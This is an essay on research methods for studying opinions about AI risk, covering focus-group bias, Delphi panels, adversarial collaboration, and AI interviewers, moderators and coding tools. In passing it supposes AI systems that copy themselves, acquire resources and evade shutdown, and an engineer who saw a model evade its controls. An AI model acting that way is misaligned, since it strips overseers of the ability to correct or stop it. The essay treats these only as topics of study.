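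A sceptic could recount the follow-up questions in the transcripts. The totals might differ a little, because someone has to judge which remarks are worried and which are hopeful, but a few disagreements shouldn't erase a gap between 75% and 30%. The sceptic could then compare the themes from the early and late groups. If participants described AI handling the most abusive callers only from the third group on, the first two groups may have missed a benefit, or they may have included different kinds of workers. The diary entry would show whether the final themes were just the ones the authors had predicted.

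The sceptic still couldn't check for some influences. The transcripts don't record whether the moderator sounded more interested in bad news, so the sceptic would need the audio, which the researchers may have promised to delete. The statement also doesn't mention the invitation. If the charity's name was at the top, workers who distrust campaigners may have stayed away from all six groups, and following up every hopeful remark would not correct for their absence.

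## Which study designs reduce these distortions?

Researchers have to prevent some distortions, such as recruitment bias, before the groups meet. They can limit others during the session or find them later in the transcripts. Evidence for most remedies is indirect, because researchers rarely run the same study with and without the remedy.

### Before the session

A neutral invitation reduces recruitment bias. In the call-centre study, the charity could have asked a university or a recruitment firm to send a broadly worded invitation. Rewriting an email costs almost nothing, but a firm charges for its work and may still miss many people. For *Understanding Public Judgements on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a study in Australia, Frost, Aquino and colleagues (2025) hired a firm that found 47 people through social media adverts and random telephone numbers. Of these, 89% had a degree,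 compared with 36% of Australians aged 15 to 74.

Quotas on prior attitude deal with self-selection more directly. In 2025, the Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE) held eight focus groups with 64 people across the UK. Each group of eight included two to four people with an existing interest in science. The recruiters asked people to choose their interests from a long list, which made it harder to guess which one affected selection.

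Quotas force researchers to turn volunteers away. In the earlier example, 1,000 invitations attracted 18 people who were very worried about AI and 14 others. To fill 32 places with ten very worried people and 22 others, roughly their shares of the population, the team would have to send about 1,570 invitations. It would then turn away 18 of the 28 very worried people who accepted. A quota also corrects only for the attitude the team asked about. The 22 others might still find AI more interesting than the people who ignored the email do.

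Separate groups for managers and staff remove an obvious reason for staff to hold back. Differences in knowledge can silence people too, so Frost and colleagues put people with programming experience in two groups of their own. The programmers asked for specific controls on how companies store and share data, mainly to protect people who know less about computers. Members of the other groups wanted controls too, but described them more vaguely and more often said that AI made them feel vulnerable themselves. In a mixed group, they might have left the subject to the programmers, but the study had no mixed group for comparison. Splitting participants by rank or knowledge can double the number of groups a study needs. It also prevents researchers from observing how these differences affect a conversation, such as when a manager cuts short a remark about backups.

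A team can find leading questions by asking two people who disagree about AI risk to review the topic guide. A sceptic would object to "How should we stop AI from escaping our control?", because it assumes AI might escape. The reviewers may also discover they mean different things by "control".

Adversarial collaborations, in which researchers with opposing theories design a study together, provide some evidence that this helps. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 people from 13 such projects for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. One said that having to justify methods exposed choices that another team might find arbitrary. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project, partly because of long arguments about methods, but thought the results were very good. Their accounts may be too favourable because nobody who had abandoned a project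 replied, although the researchers had contacted members of a failed collaboration.

### During the session

Asking participants to write down an answer before anyone speaks records their views before the group can influence them, and takes about five minutes. Frost and colleagues did this with Zoom polls in June 2022 in eight "dialogue groups", which are modified focus groups where people discuss what ought to happen, often in response to a scenario.

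Participants first rated their view of the development of AI on a five-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". Volunteers explained their answers, and the moderator asked whether anyone wanted to change theirs after hearing these reasons. The group then did the same for AI in health care. Finally, participants talked about times they had experienced worrying symptoms, watched a video about an app that checks symptoms, and discussed when they would use it.

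By the end, participants had moved towards "somewhat support" from both sides. Frost and colleagues conclude that information and other viewpoints can change people's opinions. However, "somewhat support" was also the most common position, so some people may just have gone along with the group. The moderator's question about changing answers may also have acted as a demand cue. The groups at least showed no sign of polarisation, which would have pushed these mostly supportive participants towards "strongly support". To find out why people moved, the team could have asked each person to write down privately which argument had changed their mind.

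Structured turns, in which the moderator asks everyone to answer a question before open discussion begins, prevent talkative participants from taking up all the time. But going round the table can recreate the conformity pressure of Asch's line experiment, because the eighth speaker has already heard seven answers. If participants write their answers down first and then read them out, they would have to depart from their notes to conform. Starting with the most junior person also helps. At two minutes each, one round in a group of eight takes 16 minutes, and too many rounds would turn the discussion into a series of short interviews. Text chat, which drew more dissent in the groups on pregnancy and Zika, lets participants answer at the same time.

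A moderator with no stake in the result gives participants less reason to praise a programme or hide their doubts about it. In *Challenges and perceptions of dental undergraduate students regarding active learning*, a master's student moderated discussions among dental students while two undergraduates observed. The participants knew none of them, and the three presumably had no influence over anyone's marks. Training and a pilot session helped the team correct the moderator's posture and tone of voice, which can both hint at the answers researchers want. The study had no teacher-led groups for comparison, so it can't show how much the choice of moderator mattered. An outsider also costs money and may miss the importance of a half-finished remark about, say, a permission check.

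It may be hard to find a moderator with no opinion about AI risk, so a team could use two with opposing views. If they led a session together, participants might treat it as a debate and pick a side. It would be more informative for each to lead a randomly chosen half of the groups. Their influences should then partly cancel out, and comparing their groups would show how much the moderator matters. This takes many groups. Suppose that participants rate their worry from 0 to 100, and that group averages have a standard deviation of 10 points. If each moderator leads three groups, the difference between the moderators' averages has a standard error of

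10 × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 8 points.

Even a gap of 15 points could then be due to chance.

### After the session

Interviewing some participants alone can reveal opinions that they kept from the group. After its focus groups, CaSE interviewed ten participants online for half an hour each. It also had 12 participants answer six questions in videos they recorded on their phones, with no moderator present. CaSE wanted more detail, views on new subjects and any second thoughts, and was not testing for group pressure. To test for it, a team would have to repeat a question from the group, and should include people who had said little. A new interviewer would be best, because participants may have been hiding something from the moderator. Interviews can take a lot of researchers' time, though, about 11 hours each in the comparison of methods for evaluating a stroke device.

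Independent coding limits the influence of one analyst's expectations. Teams often report how far two coders agree as kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose both analysts label 80% of remarks "worried" and 20% "not worried". They would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of remarks by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69.

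Agreement between two coders is more convincing when one fears AI and the other doesn't than when both work for an AI safety organisation, because colleagues there might both label jokes about robots as fear.

Frost and colleagues used Braun and Clarke's reflexive thematic analysis, so they did not measure agreement between coders. Emma Frost coded all the material and discussed her decisions with Stacy Carter, who had helped moderate several of the groups and had run similar studies. This takes less work than coding everything twice, and Carter knew enough to challenge the interpretations. But Carter also supervised the project, so Frost may have found it hard to disagree with her.

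Analysts can also search for contrary cases, meaning passages that don't fit a theme. In the Australian polls, one participant chose "neither support nor oppose" while strongly opposing AI as intrusive and strongly supporting it because it might find a tumour. An analyst who read only the poll would have mistaken this answer for indifference. A colleague who doubts the theme is the best person to do the search, which adds some hours of work and can't recover opinions that nobody expressed.

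Checking interpretations with participants gives them some say in the conclusions but doesn't reliably test whether those conclusions are right. Polite participants may approve whatever they receive, and others may deny a remark they now regret. The residents who said "you can't complain" might reject the suggestion that they feared the staff, even if it was true. One person also can't confirm a theme drawn from eight groups. Researchers will learn more by asking "What did we get wrong?" than by asking for approval, but replies may take weeks and come only from the keenest participants.

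Researchers can report their methods using the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research (COREQ), a 32-item checklist published in 2007. Eight items concern the research team, including its relationship with participants. Fifteen cover the study design, such as how many people refused to take part, and nine cover the analysis and findings. The checklist can help readers find distortions, although it doesn't remove them. Completing it takes little time compared with the research itself.

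Reporting has improved somewhat since COREQ appeared. *A meta-review demonstrates improved reporting quality of qualitative reviews* (de Jong, van der Willik et al., 2021) collected scores that reviewers had given to 2,775 studies. Among studies with complete scores, the average rose from 15.5 items before 2007 to 17.7 in 2009–2019, but the items most relevant to power hardly improved. COREQ may have contributed to the rise, though journals and research methods also changed over those years.

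| Item | Studies reporting it before 2007 | Studies reporting it in 2009–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of coders | 49% | 66% |
| Saturation | 20% | 35% |
| People who refused or dropped out | 39% | 45% |
| Earlier relationship with participants | 18% | 18% |
| What participants knew about the interviewer | 15% | 16% |
| Whether participants checked the findings | 19% | 19% |

Reporting is worse in some fields. *Critical Appraisal of Qualitative Studies of Muslim Females’ Perceptions of Physical Activity* found that only 15% of 56 studies reported how many people refused to take part or dropped out, and why.

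A COREQ score does not measure a study's quality. The Danish team could tick the item about its relationship with participants, even though that relationship was the problem. Scores are also imprecise. In *Patient-reported outcomes and experiences from the perspective of colorectal cancer survivors*, two reviewers disagreed on an average of five of the 32 items per paper. *Identifying and understanding the health-related quality of life outcomes* cites criticism that the checklist includes steps that don't suit every qualitative method, and drops 19 of the items.

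Researchers can also follow COREQ and still misstate what they asked. The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts what share of their panel would say in 2030 that progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23%. According to a comment on the institute's post *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported such results as plain probabilities and corrected the wording after criticism. An expert might expect 23% of the panel to answer "rapid" while thinking rapid progress much less likely than that.

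### A panel whose members never meet

A Delphi panel prevents deference to particular people by keeping participants apart and anonymous. In September 2025, the 272 experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues rated AI risks in an online survey and could explain their ratings. In October, they saw charts of the whole panel's answers and other experts' anonymous comments, and could change their own ratings. They repeated this in November with the October results.

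A graduate student's comment could therefore count as much as a professor's, and nobody had to contradict the professor in person. But experts could see what the majority thought. Someone who put the chance of a catastrophe at 2% might raise the estimate after seeing that most people had chosen higher figures, without reading a better argument. The researchers could have separated persuasion from conformity by showing half the panel only the comments and the other half only the charts. To save time, the researchers also filled in each expert's earlier answers, which made those answers easy to leave unchanged.

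The experts agreed most about the extremes when they rated who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for it, but they differed sharply on how likely catastrophic outcomes were. Only 214 of them completed all three rounds. If experts with unusual opinions were more likely to drop out, the remaining panel would seem more united than the original panel was.

Anonymity cannot correct recruitment bias. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 experts from their own database or on the recommendation of other participants, and 163 of them completed the survey. The remaining 109 or so, about 40% of the panel, presumably came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form. The team warns that self-nominated experts may be more worried than others. For most questions, experts also rated only risks in their own fields, and some may have chosen a field because they feared its risks.

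Suppose worried experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 25% and other experts put it at 5%. A panel in which 70% are worried would average 19%, while one in which 40% are worried would average 13%. Further rounds might increase agreement within either panel, but they wouldn't show which mix of experts was right.

When a summary leaves out who made a judgement, readers can easily forget that it is a judgement. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* states in a heading that 18 of 24 kinds of risk "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The text below the heading attributes this estimate to the experts.

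### Looking for the questions that divide two camps

Saeri and colleagues suggest adversarial collaboration for disagreements that a Delphi panel leaves unresolved. The Forecasting Research Institute tried adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. It also recruited 11 concerned experts whom it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) above 10%.

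Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. They summarised each other's views and then looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, known by about 2030, would change their forecasts for 2100. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. The staff turned the most promising into 33 questions to forecast in about ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each.

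Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider a catastrophe if it happened. The researchers used these estimates to calculate how much answering each question would reduce disagreement. The strongest crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The table shows how two participants, under pseudonyms, would respond.

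| Chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Blake, a sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake thought there was a 15% chance that evaluators would find these abilities, and Yael thought there was a 31.5% chance. The researchers combined the two estimates into 22.2%. The expected gap is therefore

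0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points,

although the report gives 21.5. So one of the best questions that two months of work produced would remove only about a twentieth of the disagreement. It would do so mainly if evaluators did not find the abilities, because Yael would then be less worried. If they did find them, the gap would grow. The Hugging Face incident does not settle the question by itself, because an evaluator would have to find all three abilities.

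During the project, the sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to how policymakers and the public had responded to AI after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why their views changed so little. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups also thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100.

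The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed mainly about how fast the world could change and which evidence to trust. The sceptics assumed that change is usually slow and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group reasoned that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, not far below the concerned group's 40%.

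Another proposed crux was whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. This would have reassured the concerned group, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered said it would make no difference to them.

Participants were also unlikely to change their minds much, because the institute chose people with strongly opposed views, many of whom had probably already considered and rejected the other side's main arguments. Staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, had some influence on the arguments, since they recommended concerned participants and suggested reading on AI risk for the sceptics. This can't explain why the sceptics barely changed their views, because the reading favoured the concerned side. In a more balanced design, each group would choose reading for the other.

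The results resemble what Isch and colleagues heard from participants in other fields, who rarely gave up a theory but often came to understand the problem better. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". The method can still help focus group researchers, because people have probably understood an opponent's position if the opponent accepts their summary of it. Rosenberg and colleagues also shared their results with participants, who suggested changes to how the report interpreted their disagreement. An interpretation that both camps can correct is less likely to favour one of them.

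### A design for one study

Suppose a university team wants to know how AI company staff and the public judge the risk of losing control of AI systems. It could hold 16 focus groups of six people, 96 participants in all.

| Participants | Groups |
|---|---|
| Members of the public without a degree | 4 |
| Members of the public with a degree | 4 |
| AI company staff who manage nobody | 4 |
| AI company managers | 4 |

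Four companies each provide one group of staff and one of managers. Nobody shares a group with a member of their own team. The public groups exclude anyone who works in software. The researchers recruit company staff through professional associations and personal approaches, not through their employers, and a recruitment firm finds participants for the public groups.

In one design, the university sends an invitation that mentions "technology and decisions". People who reply rate their worry about ten subjects, including losing control of AI. Each group has two people who are very worried about losing control of AI, two who are slightly worried and two who are not, so no side starts with a majority. The team explains the exact topic before anyone consents and records how many people withdraw.

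Two outside experts review the topic guide, one who thinks loss of control is likely and one who doubts it. Each expert also summarises the other's position until the other is satisfied with the summary, then writes a one-page argument. The team hires two professional moderators with no ties to AI companies or campaigns. The moderators also disagree about the risk, but they don't tell participants their views.

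| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | Participants privately write what "losing control of AI" means to them, how likely they think it is and why |
| 10–20 | An assistant reads out a short version of each answer, in random order and without names |
| 20–60 | Participants discuss the subject without any stimulus |
| 60–85 | They read and discuss the two experts' arguments |
| 85–95 | They privately answer the first questions again, name any argument that changed their mind, and write down anything they chose not to say |

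Two moderators and two possible orders for the experts' arguments make four combinations. The team randomly assigns one group of each kind to each combination, so each moderator leads eight groups. Under the earlier assumptions, this reduces the standard error of the difference between the moderators from 8 points to 5.

The written answers help the team interpret silence. An engineer might write that loss of control has a 40% chance, say nothing while colleagues call it science fiction, and write 40% again at the end. From the transcript alone, she would have seemed to agree with them. If she instead wrote 15% at the end and named an argument about off switches, persuasion would better explain her silence.

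Within two weeks, someone other than the moderators interviews 24 participants individually, six from each kind of group. The team picks half of them at random and half because they said little or contradicted their written answers. Two analysts with opposing views then code all the transcripts separately, without knowing who moderated which group. They report their agreement on simple facts, such as who mentioned off switches, and publish competing interpretations where they can't agree. Each analyst also searches for cases that contradict the themes they find most convincing. Participants receive a short summary and say what is wrong or missing, but they can't veto a finding. The article follows the COREQ checklist, and the team publishes the topic guide and the number of people who declined.

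All this would take a lot of researchers' time. At the rates in the stroke device study, 16 focus groups would take about 300 hours and 24 interviews about 270. The sessions would also be twice as long as in that study, and a second analyst would add more work.

Several distortions would remain. The quotas cover only prior worry, so people who dislike discussions or distrust universities would still be missing. The first written question mentions losing control, so the study can't show how often people would think of it unprompted. Two written arguments make the debate look simpler than it is, and the moderators could share an assumption that neither notices. With only one group of each rank per company, the team couldn't draw conclusions about any particular employer.

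The largest gap would probably be among the company staff. Some would not trust a promise of anonymity, even on a private form, because a colleague might recognise their story. An engineer who had seen a model evade its controls might have signed an agreement not to discuss it. She could decline the invitation, or come and talk only about incidents already in the news.

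## Does it help to let an AI model moderate or analyse?

An engineer who has seen a model evade its controls might tell a chatbot what she would not tell a room of colleagues. A chatbot has no say over her promotion and won't look shocked by her answer. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) suggests AI interviewers for subjects such as money and sexuality, where people may want to look good to a human interviewer. But someone still chooses the model, writes its instructions and decides what to do with the answers. Recent experiments show that AI interviewers can collect a lot of text quickly, but not that people are more honest with them.

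### Interviews

In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a chat interview with either an AI model or one of two trained but non-expert humans. The interviews were about times when the students had needed help with their studies. All the interviewers used the same questions and the same chat window, and the students knew whether their interviewer was an AI or a human.

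| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 31 | 14 |
| Text per interview | 3,244 characters | 1,968 characters |
| Text per answer | 112 characters | 150 characters |
| How specific the answers were (1–5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Students who skipped a question | 5 of 20 | 0 of 21 |

The AI collected more text mainly because it took three seconds to produce a question, while the humans took 39. That advantage would probably shrink in a spoken interview. The differences in answer length and specificity could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a human advantage of up to 0.7 points in specificity.

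The skipped questions are harder to interpret. Students may have found it less awkward to refuse a machine, which would give them more control over the interview. They may also have grown tired of the questions, since seven of the 20 AI interviews reached the 44-question limit.

Guven and colleagues used a small model, so a current one might do better, but newer models need testing too. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) found that their AI interviewer got worse when they replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 without changing the instructions. It lost focus and asked too many follow-up questions, so they went back to GPT-4o.

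Their study also shows that AI interviews can lose many participants. They assigned 1,039 people in Germany to discuss migration with an AI by voice, by text or in whichever way they preferred, but could analyse only 571. They lost about a quarter of the sample because participants had to type in an identification number and the records didn't match. Most of the others who dropped out had to use voice. Those who finished rated the interview well, but many would still choose an ordinary survey next time. The study had no human interviewers for comparison, so it can't show whether people would have stayed longer with one.

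Interviewers ask follow-up questions to get more depth. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), only 13 of 66 participants said the AI's follow-ups had helped them give more detail, and 19 found its questions too generic. Wuttke and colleagues also cite research in which interviews by AI produced less rich material than interviews by experts.

The evidence on candour with AI interviewers mostly measures how comfortable respondents feel. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) reports that most respondents felt at least as comfortable discussing subjects such as crime and personal finances with an AI as with a human. But comfort is a poor guide to candour, as the in-person groups on pregnancy and Zika showed. A better test would be to ask employees whether they use a chatbot that their employer has banned, and compare the number who admit it to an AI and to a human with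 the number of users in the company's network records.

### One moderator for every group

Using the same AI in every session makes the sessions more consistent, but it also repeats any bias the AI has. *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* (2025) cites many studies that found political and demographic biases in language models, and notes that these biases can grow during a discussion.

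Suppose that each interviewer shifts participants' average worry about AI, on a scale from 0 to 100, by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points. If 25 people share the interviews equally, their influences partly cancel out, and the typical error in the overall average is

5 ÷ √25 = 1 point.

If one AI model conducts every interview, the typical error stays at 5 points, even with 80,000 participants. A claim about how worried people are would be unsound, but comparisons between nurses and drivers may still be sound, because the model could shift both groups' answers by the same amount.

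### Guiding a discussion

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates in an online chat. Each member had some facts that the others lacked, so a group could find the right candidate only by sharing them. In two-thirds of the groups, an AI that had not been given the right answer summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against a choice that the group was settling on too quickly.

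Of the groups with an AI, 56.5% unanimously chose the best candidate, compared with 32.6% of groups without one. Six facts about that candidate were each known to only one member. When the AI wrote to the whole group, members shared an average of 2.3 of these facts, up from 1.7. A focus group moderator would welcome this. But groups with an AI also sent about 60% more messages agreeing on a choice, which is useful for a hiring committee but less so for a focus group. *Designing AI-Supported Focus Groups* (2026) asks whether an AI should preserve productive tension or reduce it. An AI that reduced disagreement would make a focus group on AI risk look more united than it was.

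An AI can also prepare people before they meet. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment at Google DeepMind with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies by text, such as police use of live facial recognition. Beforehand, each participant spent seven minutes talking to an AI that asked about their reasons and the other side's, answering similar questions alone in writing, or watching an unrelated video.

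The researchers scored each discussion for how well people justified their views, respected counterarguments and looked for common ground. Groups prepared by the AI scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than those that had written alone. Of the AI groups, 61.8% scored above the median video group, compared with the 50% expected if there were no difference. Only groups whose members disagreed at the start showed a clear improvement, which matters because focus group researchers often bring similar people together.

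Google's Gemma 4 both led the reflection and scored the discussions, so it might have given higher scores to the style of argument that its own questions encouraged. Li and colleagues checked its scores against a second Google model and against human judgements of 108 messages, which makes this bias less likely. Having people who didn't know the conditions score whole discussions would have been a stronger check.

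Reflection also changed opinions before the discussion began. After talking to the AI, 30.1% of participants changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23.0% after writing alone and 17.4% after the video. By the end, opinions had changed by about the same amount in all three conditions, so there is no sign that the AI changed them more overall. A researcher who wants to know what people already think should still record their answers before any reflection. Writing alone has a drawback too, because it left people with slightly more extreme positions than the video did.

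Neither experiment included a human facilitator, so they show that an AI can be better than no help but not whether it is better than a good moderator.

### Coding transcripts

In *DeTAILS*, Sharma, Cochrane and Wallace (2025) tested an analysis tool of the same name with 18 qualitative researchers. Each researcher supplied research questions and a few related papers. A language model then suggested concepts, coded 30 Reddit discussions and grouped the codes into themes. The researcher could edit its output at every step. The process took about 33 minutes, while Sharma and colleagues say it typically takes seven to eight hours by hand.

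The tool changed what the researchers questioned. They often checked whether a quotation fitted its code, but less often whether their own assumptions had influenced the analysis. One was pleased that the output "verifies what I'm thinking". Another suspected that the AI was trying to "manage our expectations", and a third felt too lazy to deserve the title of researcher. One said she would probably spend a week checking the results before using them in a study, which would use up the time saved.

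Sharma and colleagues measured how closely the researchers' final versions matched the tool's suggestions, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. The themes scored 1. The suggested themes may have been very good, but the researchers may also have trusted them too readily or been tired near the end of a two-hour session. Agreement after seeing a suggestion is much weaker evidence than agreement between two people who coded separately.

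Models also tend to mirror what researchers already believe and can amplify their biases, according to *Technological Reflexivity in Practice*, a 2026 conference paper. DeTAILS is exposed to this problem because it starts from the researcher's own questions and reading. If a charity asks "Why do call-centre workers fear AI?", the model may label a complaint about slow software as fear, and the charity may take this as independent confirmation.

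An analyst can test for this by running the same transcripts through the model twice, once with that question and once with "What do call-centre workers like about AI?" A human then needs to reread the passages whose codes change. The analyst could also code a sample before seeing any of the AI's suggestions. One of the 18 researchers wanted to code first and have the AI add to the coding only later.

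### The open letter and its critics

Some researchers reject these tools altogether. In *We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025), 419 qualitative researchers from 32 countries argue that reflexive analysis requires a subjective human who examines their own position. Braun and Clarke are among the letter's five authors. *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)* (Glessmer, 2026) summarises the letter's three arguments: generative AI cannot make meaning, humans should do qualitative research, and the technology harms the environment and the workers who filter out toxic content.

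*Qualitative researchers’ AI rejection is based on identity, not reason* (Goh, 2026) replies that researchers who use AI tools carefully are finding that the tools can help to make meaning. *Beyond Binary Positions* (Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues, 2026) argues that total rejection could stop methods from developing. *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?* (Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer) points out that generative AI is not a single method, and that researchers can configure many open models for their own purposes. *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI* (Greenhalgh) shares the letter's concerns about meaning, bias and the environment, but distinguishes AI-led analysis from human-led analysis.

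The letter makes a strong case against leaving the interpretation to a model, which has no experience to examine. A researcher who once worked in a call centre can ask whether she is reading her old job into a remark about handling time. The argument is weaker against a researcher who reads every transcript and then asks a model to find passages that contradict her favourite theme. She still has to decide what they mean, and the search may make her more reflexive. The DeTAILS results give the letter some support, since the tool drew attention away from the researchers' own assumptions, but in that study the model coded first.

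The letter also concerns only reflexive approaches. It gives no methodological reason against using a model to count how many participants mentioned redundancy, and someone can check that count against the transcripts. The environmental and labour objections also apply to that task, however accurate the model is.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research* (Dellafiore, 2026), 14 Italian experts similarly saw practical benefits in using AI for transcription and data management but doubted that it could do complex interpretation.

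### Answers written by a chatbot

Participants may use AI to write some of their answers even when a human moderates. *Participant Use of Artificial Intelligence in Online Focus Groups* (Stafford, Preston and Pike, 2024) describes 12 groups held over Zoom in May and June 2023 about how hunger and fullness affect people's feelings about their bodies. Of the 78 participants, 42 typed at least one answer in the chat box, often saying that their microphones didn't work. The researchers suspect that nine of them used a chatbot.

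Several clues made them suspicious:

- Participants who had made spelling and grammar mistakes suddenly wrote polished paragraphs.
- One person produced a faultless 37-word answer in 21 seconds. That is about 106 words a minute, twice the average speed for copying a sentence.
- Some answers used American spelling, although the study was for people living in the UK.
- Answers were vague and described no particular occasion. One participant wrote about the importance of listening to the body, then did not reply when asked to explain.

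The researchers also put the same questions to ChatGPT and flagged participants whose answers were, on average, at least 10% similar to its answers. This test is weak because the length of a reply limits its score. The test counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, as a share of the longer text. If ChatGPT's answer has 1,500 characters, a 30-character reply can score at most 2%, while a 300-character reply can score up to 20%, whoever wrote it. The test could therefore flag people who write long answers and miss those who paste one short sentence from ChatGPT.

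Six of the nine participants suspected of using ChatGPT were in the same group. If the suspicions are right, a theme from that group could come more from ChatGPT than from participants' experience. Stafford and colleagues suggest analysing the data with and without the suspected answers to see whether the themes change. Requiring microphones would make pasting harder, but it would exclude some people with speech difficulties and those who can't talk privately at home. Researchers who choose text chat because it encourages dissent face the same problem.

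Some participants may use a chatbot to express their own views, perhaps because English is not their first language. Researchers can ask them to disclose this. But in a group on AI risk, a pasted answer may contain a chatbot's explanation of why people fear AI rather than the participant's own reasons.

### Simulated participants

A researcher could also ask a model to play all the participants. Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, gave a model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and had it answer survey questions as each of them would. The model matched their answers 85% as well as they matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. If someone gave the same answer 80% of the time, for instance, the model would match their answers about 68% of the time.

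That is impressive for fixed questions, but it doesn't show that simulated people would behave like a real focus group, where the discussion also depends on who interrupts, who gives way and who remembers an incident nobody else knew about. The simulations also needed a long interview with each real person. Without one, a model relies on its training data, which Stafford and colleagues warn favours Western, educated and wealthy people and contains little about many clinical groups.

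Simulated participants can help a team find confusing questions before a session, but they can't reveal facts that only a company's engineers know, such as that its permission check doesn't cover backups.

### When the interviewer is the topic

An AI moderator can itself influence how participants see the risks of AI. A pleasant ten-minute conversation with a competent chatbot may make the technology seem safer. A chatbot that repeats itself, as the one in Guven and colleagues' study did on its first day, may seem too incapable to be dangerous. Some participants may also feel rude telling a chatbot that systems like it could wipe out humanity, and some may assume that it knows more about the subject than they do.

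The company behind the interviewer may have its own interest in the answers. Anthropic (2025) had its model Claude interview 1,250 professionals about AI at work. It then invited Claude users to a second study, and 80,508 took part. Anthropic uses the findings to help shape Claude and shares them with policymakers. It makes the product under discussion, wrote the interviewer's instructions and chose what to publish, so it has more power over the results than an ordinary moderator does. For later interviews, Anthropic tells participants that it may combine their answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude, which could make some of them more careful about what they say.

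In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 6.7% of participants raised existential risk, while 26.7% worried about unreliable answers and 11.7% thought AI was too restricted. The interviewer is only one of several possible explanations for the low figure for existential risk. All the participants used Claude, and the interview asked what they wanted from AI before asking what could go wrong. Claude also sorted the answers, using separate categories for malicious use, including biological weapons, and for AI that makes decisions without oversight.

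Anthropic acknowledges in its report on the professionals that talking to an AI about AI could have changed people's answers, but it did not measure this. It found that 65% of the professionals described their use of AI mainly as collaboration, whereas 47% of tasks in a separate sample of Claude conversations fitted that description. The two samples contained different people, so the gap can't be attributed to the interviewer. Anthropic published the professionals' transcripts, so outsiders can recode them, perhaps with another company's model, but they can't find out what the same people would have told a human.

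No published study seems to have measured this effect. An experiment could randomly assign people to a human or an AI interviewer and to one of two subjects, AI or pandemics, then compare the share in each group who mention a catastrophe.

| Subject | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 50% | 38% | 12 points |
| Pandemics | 50% | 46% | 4 points |

People mention catastrophes less often to the AI on both subjects, so 4 of the 12 points may have nothing to do with the topic. The other 8 would be the effect of asking about AI through an AI. To estimate those 8 points with a standard error of 4, the researchers would need about 615 people in each of the four conditions. Humans would have to conduct 1,230 of the interviews, which would take 615 hours at half an hour each.

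Testing whether the company influences people's answers would be cheaper, because an AI could conduct every interview. A university could run an openly available model on its own servers, as Guven and colleagues did. The company that made the model would use it to ask the same questions on its own website. The researchers would randomly assign people to one of the two interviews and tell them who would read their answers. If people mentioned losing control of AI much more often to the university, they were probably holding back from the company.
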